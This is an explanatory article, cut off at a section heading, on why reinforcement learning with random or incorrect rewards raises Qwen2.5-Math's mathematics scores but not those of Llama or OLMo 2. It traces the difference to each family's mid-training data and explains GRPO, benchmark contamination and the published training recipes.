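# How mid-training on synthetic reasoning and code data makes reinforcement-learning results specific to one model family

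## Background: training stages, checkable rewards and model families

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model from Alibaba, gains about 21 percentage points on a standard mathematics test from reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random. Llama models from Meta and OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly gain nothing from the same procedure, or get worse.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported both results. A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the gain must come from something else, and a likely source is each model's earlier training. Much of the discussion has focused on one stage of that training, known as mid-training.

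### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied body of text, most of it from the web. Mid-training usually keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, selected mix of text, often rich in mathematics, program code and worked solutions. Some of this text may be synthetic, meaning that another language model wrote or rewrote it. These two stages produce a base model, which can continue a text but has not been separately trained to follow requests.

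Next comes instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces its own responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model based on their scores. These two stages make up post-training. This sequence can vary, and many of the experiments on Qwen skip instruction tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

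In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define mid-training as a stage whose "computational and data (token) requirements are intermediate between pre-training and post-training", and in which developers pursue a specific objective by significantly changing the quality and distribution of the data, the model's architecture, or both. Their examples of objectives include new subject domains and languages, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), large-scale use of synthetic data, and preparation for post-training. They acknowledge in a footnote that mid-training has no precise or widely agreed definition.

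Papers use the term "mid-training" differently. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, apply it to any intermediate phase, and add that the data are typically more specialized than pretraining data but still include some general text. That general text distinguishes it from continued pretraining, where developers typically switch entirely to specialized data. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, found that developers' reports also differ. For Microsoft's phi-3.5 the term covers multilingual and long-context data, while for OLMo 2 it refers to a phase with a falling learning rate and a changing data mix. *ArchSpace* (2026) applies it to a run that only lengthens the context window, and Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, use it for reinforcement learning on ordinary pretraining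 text. Two "mid-trained" models may therefore have little in common, so a comparison between them has to start from their data. For the coin-toss puzzle, the relevant kind of mid-training is the kind that adds mathematics, code and synthetic solutions.

The effects of such a stage can be quite narrow. Liu and colleagues trained small models on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text, introduced a specialized mix partway through, and then fine-tuned each model on a target task. They measured loss, the error in predicting held-out text, where lower is better. In their one-billion-parameter model, a mix with 20% code cut the loss on Python code from 2.17 to 1.89, while a mix with 12% mathematics did not change it. On grade-school mathematics problems, the mathematics mix cut the loss from 0.94 to 0.85, and the code mix cut it only to 0.93. The fine-tuning was supervised, so the experiment does not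 directly test reinforcement learning, but it makes it plausible that two models of similar general ability can differ a good deal in one skill.

A model family, such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3 or OLMo 2, is a group of models from one developer. These models usually share much of their training data and recipe, so they tend to have the same strengths and gaps.

### What a model tends to do before any reward

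When reinforcement learning starts, a model is already more likely to produce some responses than others. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different responses at that point.

Suppose a model answers a certain problem by writing a short program 65% of the time and by reasoning in ordinary prose 35% of the time, which is close to the split that Shao and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Suppose also that the program leads to the right answer 60% of the time and the prose 30% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 0.65 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.30, or 49.5%. If training moves the split to 90% and 10%, accuracy rises to 57%, although the model has become no better at either method. Getting a model to use a skill it already has more often is called elicitation. Teaching the model a new skill can also raise accuracy, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two has happened.

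The prior also limits what reinforcement learning can teach. The algorithm scores only the responses that the model produces, so a behaviour with a probability near zero almost never earns a reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this with a deliberately arbitrary task, in which models earned a reward only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time and made no progress for about 40 steps before learning it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models also differ in size, but the pattern held when Clay and colleagues changed the prior directly. Models first fine-tuned towards the quotation learned it quickly, while models fine-tuned away from it failed. A graded reward, which gives partial credit for near misses,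 could avoid this problem, so the limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards, the usual kind in mathematics.

### One step of GRPO

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response, typically by comparing the final answer with a stored one, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Many experiments in this area use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO omits that network and compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

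A step begins with a prompt *x*, for which the model samples a group of *G* responses, or rollouts. Shao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use groups of 16. The checker gives rollout *i* a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards.

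Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update will push up the probability of the first two rollouts and push down that of the other two. (Some software divides by *G* − 1 when it computes the standard deviation. The advantages are then ±0.87, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.)

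A rollout's advantage is larger in magnitude when its reward is more unusual within its group. If only one rollout in 16 earns a reward, its advantage is about 3.9, while each of the others gets −0.26. If all the rewards are equal, the numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator are both zero. Implementations can add a small constant to the denominator, as Tian and colleagues do, which makes the advantages zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

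Correctness affects this formula only through the rewards. If coin tosses set the rewards, two heads and two tails give the same +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the algorithm runs as before.

The advantages then go into the objective that the update tries to increase. With slightly different symbols from those in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

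with

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns with those weights.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ stands for the probabilities at the moment when the model sampled the rollouts.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the groups of rollouts sampled for them.
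- $y_i$ is the *i*-th rollout and $|y_i|$ its length in tokens; $y_{i,t}$ is its *t*-th token, and $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio: how much more or less likely the token has become since sampling.
- The function clip returns the ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise returns the nearer of those two bounds.
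- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Shao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both set it to zero, so in their experiments the last term disappears.

To see how clipping works, take a token that had probability 0.50 at sampling, in a rollout with advantage +1, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.2, the value that Shao and colleagues use. Raising the token's probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.60, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that point the minimum in the formula stays at 1.2, so raising the probability further gains nothing. If the advantage is −1 instead, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.40. Clipping doesn't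 apply when the probability has moved in the direction opposite to the one the advantage favors. For example, if other changes to the weights have lowered the rewarded token's probability to 0.30, the minimum selects the unclipped ratio, and raising the probability still increases the objective.

At the first update after sampling, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ are identical, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping can take effect in later updates, and experimenters usually make several updates from each batch of rollouts. Shao and colleagues sample 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts and use 128 rollouts per update, so they make eight updates before sampling again. They attribute the gains from random rewards to a bias that clipping introduces, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation.

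### Scores and tests

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with a single response, and pass@k is the share for which at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. If every response to every problem has a 10% chance of being right, pass@1 is 10%, while pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise pass@1 a great deal just by making the model reliably give answers that it used to reach one time in ten. On their smaller tests, Shao and colleagues report average accuracy over eight responses, which gives a steadier estimate of pass@1 than a single response would and is quite different from pass@8.

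The age of a test matters as well, since a model may have met an older test's questions or answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024, Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.2 from September 2024, and OLMo 2 from November 2024. Five tests recur in the experiments on these models:

- **MATH-500** has 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics that appeared in 2021, three years before any of these models.
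- **AMC** consists of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students. The AMC23 set, which Wang and colleagues use, carries problems from 2023 and is also older than the models.
- **AIME 2024** has 30 harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination of early 2024, some months before the first of these models came out.
- **AIME 2025** has the 30 problems of the following year, which Shao and colleagues note are later than the knowledge cutoff of every model they tested.
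- **LiveMathBench** is a collection that its maintainers renew with recent problems. Its May 2025 version is newer than all the models above.

A single answer changes an AIME score by 3.3 points, so a modest gain there may be luck. MATH-500 has much less of this noise, but its problems have been in circulation the longest.

### Why so many experiments used Qwen2.5

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model could produce long and effective chains of reasoning. R1-Zero's base model was far too large for most university groups. According to Wang and colleagues, projects such as SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero then tried the method on smaller base models, particularly from the Qwen series, and obtained notable improvements. Researchers had difficulty repeating this success on Llama.

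Researchers had good practical reasons to choose Qwen2.5. Anyone could download the weights, the models reasoned well for their size, and they came in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A single run on a model of about seven billion parameters took Shao and colleagues about a day on eight A100 graphics processors, which an academic budget can cover. They call Qwen the "de facto choice" for open RLVR research and cite ten recent papers that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Success probably reinforced the choice, because a group that tries a new reward on two models and sees it work on one has a reason to continue with that one.

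Researchers still test reinforcement-learning methods on Qwen2.5 models. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (September 2026) proposes a change to GRPO and trains Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, two years after Alibaba released them.

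## What Qwen, Llama and OLMo models were fed before reinforcement learning

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, including text written by other Qwen models, before anyone used random rewards to train it with reinforcement learning. The comparable stage for OLMo 2 7B contained about ten billion tokens of mathematics per run, much of it of a different kind. We know far more about OLMo's training data because the Allen Institute publishes it, while Alibaba and Meta only describe theirs.

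### Qwen2.5-Math

*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of a mathematical corpus. The first, with about 700 billion tokens, was used to train the older Qwen2-Math models, and Qwen2.5-Math was trained on the second, which has over a trillion. To build the corpus, the team trained a classifier to find mathematical pages in web crawls, removed near-duplicates, and used a small Qwen2 model to score the quality of the remaining text. The corpus also contains encyclopedias, exam questions and code snippets.

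The synthetic part consists largely of question-answer pairs. A general model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, extracted and tidied pairs from the collected documents and wrote new ones. For the second version, the team added text from a specialized model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, and gathered more Chinese text, books and code repositories. Yang and colleagues don't say what share of the trillion tokens is synthetic or what share is code. They call the stage continuous pretraining. It starts from a Qwen2.5 base model and comes before any post-training, so it serves as mid-training, although it is much longer than most mid-training stages.

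Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python in its solutions although it can't run the code. The habit could come from code in the corpus, from code Qwen2.5 was trained on, or from something Yang and colleagues' report leaves out. Alibaba also produced tool-integrated reasoning data for about 395,000 problems, in which a model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and the model continues from the output. But the report describes this only as fine-tuning data for the Instruct models, not as data for the base model. Nor does it document such data reaching the base model indirectly through synthetic text from Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned only on English step-by-step solutions, not tool-integrated ones.

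Yang and colleagues discarded a training sample as contaminated if it shared a 13-token sequence with a test item and the two texts' longest common subsequence, which measures how much text appears in both in the same order, also exceeded a ratio of 0.6. They give MATH and GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems) as examples of the tests they filtered pretraining data against. For post-training data, they list every test on which they report results, including AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

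They also found that MATH's own training set contains many problems that closely resemble its test problems. In one pair, the training problem is to find the remainder when the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 is divided by 8, and the test problem is the same except that the divisor is 9. They removed such problems too. This filter is reasonable for copies and near copies, but it could miss a translated or thoroughly reworded problem, and the report doesn't include a count of what was removed. The filter can't establish that the corpus was free of MATH-500 questions, and researchers have since tested the finished models for signs that they were trained on those questions.

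### Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models were also trained on a large amount of this material. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba expanded its pretraining data from 7 to 18 trillion tokens and included the training data of both Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, its programming model. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes the Coder corpus as over 5.5 trillion tokens of source code, web text about code, synthetic data, mathematics and ordinary text, with code making up about 70% of the preferred mix. It is unknown how much of either corpus went into Qwen2.5.

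Shao and colleagues list Qwen2.5 among the families not specifically optimized for mathematical reasoning in pretraining. Alibaba's description suggests that it was, which could plausibly explain why the general Qwen2.5 models behave somewhat like Qwen2.5-Math in the random-reward experiments. Qwen2.5-Math may also have been trained on some of the same text twice, once through the Qwen2.5 model it started from and once in its own training stage.

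Alibaba generated further synthetic data on mathematics, code and general knowledge with the same two 72-billion-parameter models it used for the Math corpus, and filtered the output with reward models, which score the quality of a response. Its report mentions that pretraining moved through different mixtures but not what each contained. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) notes that 18 trillion tokens is a maximum and that the developers declined to disclose the count for each model size.

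The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) names three training stages: a general stage of over 30 trillion tokens, a "reasoning stage" of about 5 trillion, and a final stage of hundreds of billions that lengthens the context window. In the reasoning stage, Alibaba increased the proportion of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data and lowered the learning rate faster. This stage is mid-training, although the report doesn't call it that, and it is about a hundred times as long as OLMo 2 7B's. The report doesn't give the proportions before or after the increase.

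Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder generated trillions of tokens of Qwen3's training data, as textbooks, question-answer pairs, instructions and code snippets. Qwen3 could therefore have learned a habit of Qwen2.5-Math from this text, but nobody outside Alibaba can check how much of it contains, for example, Python solutions to mathematics problems.

### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a final pretraining mix of about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The largest model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so about 3.9 trillion were mathematics and reasoning, well above the size of the Qwen Math corpus. The comparison is rough because "mathematics and reasoning" is a broad category. Still, the amount of mathematical data can't fully explain why Llama scored lower than Qwen before any reinforcement learning. On the full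 MATH test, with four worked examples in the prompt, Yang and colleagues measured 20.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 55.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The kind of text may matter more. Meta built classifiers to find web pages with mathematical deduction, scientific reasoning, and code mixed with ordinary language. In describing its pretraining data, Meta doesn't mention using language models to generate problems and solutions on a large scale, though it discusses synthetic data at length when describing post-training.

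Llama's pretraining ended with annealing, in which Meta lowered the learning rate to zero and gave more weight to high-quality sources, including mathematics and code. The report gives the length of this stage as 40 million tokens. Meta's batch size late in pretraining was 16 million tokens, so 40 million would allow only two or three updates, hardly enough to lower the rate gradually. The figure may be a misprint for 40 billion, the amount Meta used in its annealing experiments on half-trained models, so it isn't reliable evidence that Llama lacked mid-training.

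Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of Llama 3's annealing data, but it tested the effect of including them. Annealing on the GSM8K and MATH training sets improved the 8B model's validation results by 24.0% and 6.4% respectively, but the improvement for the 405B model was negligible. A small amount of closely matched text at the end of training can evidently make a large difference to a model of the size most academic groups use. Meta's report covers only Llama 3.1, not Llama 3.2, whose 3B model Wang and colleagues compared with Qwen. They call the pretraining details of both the Llama and Qwen families opaque.

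### OLMo 2 and OLMo 3

Walsh and colleagues pretrained OLMo 2 7B on 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web, and then mid-trained it on a 50-billion-token sample of a collection named Dolmino Mix 1124. Filtered web pages make up 47.2% of the sample, mathematics 20.8%, instruction data 16.6%, and encyclopedias, academic papers and question-and-answer forums the rest. They ran the mid-training three times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting models. For the 13B and 32B models, they used samples of 100 and 300 billion tokens and repeated the mathematics two and four times.

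Almost all of the 10.7 billion tokens in the mathematics collection are synthetic. The largest part, 6.48 billion tokens, started as TinyGSM, a set of 11 million questions in the style of GSM8K with answers in Python. Walsh and colleagues kept the answers whose code would run, wrote the value of each variable next to its line, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite the result as a conversation or a worked explanation. They removed the code because prose worked much better in short trial runs that mixed each version with web text. On 200 GSM8K questions, the model scored 28.5% before the trial, 25.0% after training on the code version, and 65.5% after training on one of the prose versions. The gain from prose is too large to be noise, although the drop after training on code, which amounts to seven questions, could be.

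The OLMo 2 developers started with problems solved in code and rewrote the solutions in prose. They suggest that code suited the model poorly because only about 2% of its pretraining data was code. If OLMo 2 tends to reason in words, the published training recipe plausibly explains why. The developers targeted grade-school problems more than harder competition problems such as those in MATH-500, and they included GSM8K's own training questions along with thousands of copies with new numbers. The 7B model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.1% to 67.5% during mid-training.

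They became one in OLMo 3. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training, followed by a stage for longer contexts. Their mid-training mix contains, by their own categories:

- 19.2 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics, including the whole OLMo 2 collection
- 20 billion of code, half of it synthetic Python
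- 13.9 billion of synthetic questions and answers on general topics
- 8.3 billion of synthetic "thinking" data, meaning long written-out reasoning
- 6.1 billion of instruction data
- 32.4 billion of web pages and scientific PDFs

About 57% of the total is synthetic. One new set adds 100 similar problems to each of the 7,500 in MATH's training split, with solutions in Python and conversations explaining them. In a trial run, this set improved the MATH score by 13.2 points. OLMo 3 was thus trained on both code solutions and competition-style problems, which makes it a rather different test case from OLMo 2.

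The table compares the recipes. Its second column gives the late training stage in which developers concentrated their reasoning data, where one is identifiable.

| Model | Stage and tokens | Kinds of synthetic data described | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Staged pretraining, up to 18T in total | Mathematics, code and knowledge text from Qwen2 models | Tokens per stage and per model size; all shares; the data |
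| Qwen2.5-Math | Continued pretraining, over 1T | Question-answer pairs from Qwen2 and Qwen2-Math | Shares of synthetic data and code; the data |
| Qwen3 | Reasoning stage, about 5T of 36T | Textbooks, question-answer pairs, instructions, code | Shares in each stage; the data |
| Llama 3.1 | Annealing, 40M as printed, after most of 15.6T | None described for pretraining | Make-up of the annealing mix; the data |
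| OLMo 2 7B | Mid-training, 50B in each of three runs | Mathematics problems, conversations, textbooks | Little: the data are public |
| OLMo 3 | Mid-training, 100B | Mathematics, Python, questions and answers, reasoning traces, instructions | Little: the data are public |

### Text that crosses from one family to another

Model families are not fully separate, because some developers train their models on text generated by another family's models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the largest mathematics set in OLMo 2's mix. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 rewrite two collections of mathematical web pages, and they included 1.87 billion tokens of reasoning from QwQ, another Qwen model. For Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a large Qwen3 model wrote graduate-level science questions and then answered them. The developers filtered the answers to remove "model-specific idiosyncrasies",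 presumably because they expected their model to pick up some of Qwen3's quirks.

OLMo 2 was trained on billions of tokens of text from a Qwen model, yet it mostly failed to gain from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' tests. Training on such text is therefore not enough to reproduce Qwen's behaviour. What the text demonstrates must also matter, as must the other differences between the models.

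Synthetic text is also used well beyond a short final stage of training. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token pretraining mix for which the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 800 billion of them code. Researchers can't determine the effect of synthetic data on such a model simply by comparing it before and after mid-training.

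### Four things such data can leave behind

Mathematical training text can affect how a model approaches a problem, how it presents the answer, which answers it can recall, and whether it rechecks its work. Any of these can raise a test score. The documents below are invented examples of the kind of text that would encourage each one.

The first shows a solution strategy:

```
Problem: How many integers from 1 to 200 are divisible
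by 6 but not by 4?

We can count them directly.

print(sum(1 for n in range(1, 201)
          if n % 6 == 0 and n % 4 != 0))

Output: 17
```

A model trained on many documents like this is more likely to approach a counting problem by writing a short program and then writing the program's output itself, without running anything. It does this because the output was also text to predict during training. The strategy carries over to unfamiliar problems and works as long as the model can predict what the program would print. OLMo 3's data deliberately include solutions of this kind. Qwen2.5-Math shows the same behaviour, but we can only guess what documents it was trained on.

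An answer format is a shallower thing to learn:

> A rectangle has a perimeter of 26 and a width of 5. Its length and width add up to 13, so the length is 8 and the area is 40. The final answer is `\boxed{40}`.

The command at the end draws a box around the number, and many checking programs look for the answer there. Training on this document makes a model more likely to box its answers. A strict checker may give a reward of 0 to a model that solves the problem equally well but ends with "so the area is 40". If reinforcement learning then teaches that model to add the box, its score rises without any improvement in its geometry. Developers make choices about format well before post-training. For instance, Ettinger and colleagues compared ways of laying out instruction data in mid-training and chose to separate messages with blank lines instead of special chat markers.

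Memorized items are tied to particular questions:

> Riverton Spring Contest, Problem 9. A clock with a 12-hour dial is correct at noon today and gains 4 minutes every day. After how many days will it next show the correct time? Answer: 180.

If this page appears in the data often enough, a model may produce 180 as soon as it recognizes the problem, with or without a valid argument. If the gain is changed to 5 minutes, the correct answer is 144, but the model may still produce 180. A model that has learned a strategy should be able to solve the changed problem. Repetition probably makes memorization more likely, and developers repeat their best data, as Walsh and colleagues did for the larger OLMo 2 models.

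Finally, a document can demonstrate habits such as checking and backtracking:

> 17 × 24 = 398, so the total is 398 + 12 = 410. Let me check that. 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408. The first product was wrong. Going back, the total is 408 + 12 = 420.

A model trained on text in which the writer stops, recomputes a step and revises what follows will probably sometimes do the same. Ordinary textbooks rarely contain such passages, because authors remove their mistakes before they publish. Long reasoning traces from other models often contain them, and OLMo 3's mix has billions of tokens of these traces. The accounts of pretraining for Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math mention no such traces. If those models check their work before reinforcement learning, we can't tell from the reports where they learned to do so.

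One document can have several of these effects at once. A model trained on a page that shows a MATH problem with a Python solution and a boxed answer could learn a strategy and a format, and might also memorize the answer.

### What the recipes cannot settle

For Qwen and Llama, any link from a data source to a behaviour is a conjecture. Alibaba's reports establish that Qwen2.5-Math was trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and synthetic text, but not that any of it caused the model to reason in Python. Shao and colleagues also present the link to pretraining data as a conjecture, and they hope OLMo's open data will help later work find the origins of such behaviours.

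Meta doesn't describe synthetic problems in Llama 3's pretraining data, but that is weak evidence that there were none. The report may have omitted them, and a web crawl can include text from language models without anyone having planned it. We also can't infer the effect of mathematical data by comparing Qwen, Llama and OLMo, since they differ in much more than that data.

OLMo's training data is public, so researchers can check what the models were trained on. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), for example, uses the data to test methods of deciding whether a given text was in a model's training set, which requires knowing the true answer. It also reports that a code dataset of 1.78 million tokens, which Walsh and colleagues list in their mathematics collection, was not used in the final training. The amount is trivial, but it shows that even a detailed report can differ from what actually went into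 a model.

With OLMo's intermediate checkpoints, researchers can trace differences in reinforcement-learning results to a shorter stretch of training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B at the end of pretraining with the same model after 5 billion tokens of mid-training. They trained both versions on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, that version gained an average of 13.7 points on synthetic arithmetic problems across 16 runs, and the earlier version gained 2.9. These problems are much easier than MATH-500, which may be why random rewards helped an OLMo model here at all. Something in that short stretch of mid-training changed how the model responded to the random rewards. If the data were evenly mixed, about a billion of the 5 billion tokens were mathematics.

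Even this doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the learning rate begins its final decline at the same point. Walsh and colleagues tested that decline separately by continuing to train on the ordinary pretraining mix. The average score on their multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6% to 74.0%, but accuracy on the 200 GSM8K questions fell from 28.5% to 27.0%. The new data are therefore the more likely cause of the improvement in arithmetic. Finding out which of the new datasets was responsible would require repeating the stage with parts of the mix left out. Outsiders can do this with OLMo's releases but have no equivalent for Qwen.

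## The same reward in different families, and Qwen's code reasoning

Shao and colleagues trained ten open models with five different rewards and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They released the paper in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and presented it at that year's ICML, a machine-learning conference. The main results stayed the same between versions. In the first version, Shao and colleagues conjectured that clipping is why random rewards work, but in the revised abstract they present it as the explanation.

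All the training prompts came from DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with stored answers, and each main run lasted 300 steps.

### Five rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500. The table gives the gain from each reward.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the stored one | +29.1 |
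| Majority vote | its answer matches the model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| Format | it contains a box with something in it | +13.8 |

For the majority vote, the model answered each problem 64 times before training, and its most common answer became the label. For the incorrect labels, Shao and colleagues used the same kind of vote but kept only the problems on which the most common answer was wrong.

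Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but the model's most common answer is 18. The correct-answer reward goes to responses that end in 12. The majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards go to responses that end in 18, and the format reward goes to either if the number is in a box. The random reward is the only one that doesn't depend on the response, which makes its 21.4-point gain the hardest result to explain.

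Most of the rewards produced large gains within 50 steps. Random rewards took longer, and on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they needed more than 100 steps and added only 4.9 points on AMC. The ranking at the bottom of the table depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the 7B model scored 71.4% with the format reward and 65.0% with the random reward. By step 300, it scored about 63% with the format reward and 71% with the random reward.

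Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, hardly improved with any reward, even the correct one. Shao and colleagues suspect that its earlier training had produced the available gains. It is evidently easy to make the base model much more accurate than it is by default. The base model's starting score also depends heavily on the prompt, so 49.4% is a low estimate of what it can do.

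### The other eight models

The remaining models were Qwen2.5 at 7B and 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B (each in a base and an Instruct version), OLMo 2 7B, and OLMo 2 7B SFT, which is the same model after instruction tuning.

Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Both OLMo 2 models changed little under the spurious rewards and improved substantially only when the reward was based on correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which started at 36.8%, gained from the more informative rewards but not from the spurious ones.

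A low starting score can't be the whole reason OLMo 2 7B didn't improve when the labels were wrong. It began at 9.0% and may have been too weak to have abilities worth eliciting, but Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 3.0% and still improved.

The comparison is flawed, though, because Shao and colleagues gave a system prompt only to the Qwen2.5-Math models. They used the models' official prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, so the format reward reinforced an instruction that the other models hadn't received. This matters less for the random reward, which doesn't depend on the box, although the prompt could still affect which responses a model produces.

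A separate group ran much the same comparison. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, also trained on DeepScaleR, but with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability before clipping applies. Their results on MATH-500 were:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B (start 40.8%) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (start 32.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +30.2 | +6.1 |
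| Random | +16.7 | −5.7 |
| Incorrect label | +16.2 | −6.1 |
| Format | +14.5 | −1.0 |

The families clearly differ here too, even with the correct reward, which helped Qwen about five times as much as Llama. So Llama fails with random rewards partly because it gains little from this kind of training at all. One model is a base model and the other is instruction-tuned, which could account for some of the gap, but Shao and colleagues also found little benefit from spurious rewards in the base Llama models.

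Wu and colleagues then looked for a task on which Llama would behave like Qwen, and found one in KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning that relies little on background knowledge. Llama started at 60.4% on the benchmark's Operation puzzles. After training on logic puzzles, it gained 8.8 points with random rewards and 9.6 with incorrect labels, compared with 15.6 with correct labels. So Llama can benefit from random rewards, at least on this task.

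They conclude that spurious rewards work when a model is already good at the task, a condition they call "model-task alignment" and measure by pass@k. This fits the Operation puzzles and the mathematics results, but some of their other results fit less well. Llama started at 86.4% on KOR-Bench's Counterfactual questions, and random rewards added just 0.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B started at 45.2% on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks. That is slightly higher than its start on MATH-500, yet random rewards lowered its BBH score by 12.5 points. General competence at a task seems to help, but it doesn't reliably predict whether spurious rewards will work. The specific way a model solves the problems may matter more.

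Clay and colleagues also reproduced the random-reward gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only 100 mathematics prompts and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With a broad set of prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, random rewards made the model's output more erratic and its performance worse. OLMo 3 didn't gain from random rewards even though its mid-training data included Python solutions, so training on such solutions is evidently not enough to produce the Qwen result.

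### A newer exam

The spurious rewards looked almost as good for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 as on MATH-500. Random rewards and incorrect labels each added 10.2 points, and the format reward added 10.3, compared with 15.3 for correct answers.

On AIME 2025, which is newer than all ten models, the correct reward kept a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, which is about one fewer to eleven more correct responses out of 240 (eight per problem). Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about two points on AIME may mean nothing.

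They suspect that the newer problems are less like the text Qwen was trained on, which would leave less for a spurious reward to bring out. Memorized answers to the older problems could produce the same pattern. The 2025 exam may also have been harder for these models, since scores and gains were lower for all of them, whatever the reward. That could explain a general drop, but it doesn't easily explain why the gains from the spurious rewards shrank so much more than the gains from the correct one.

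### Writing Python without running it

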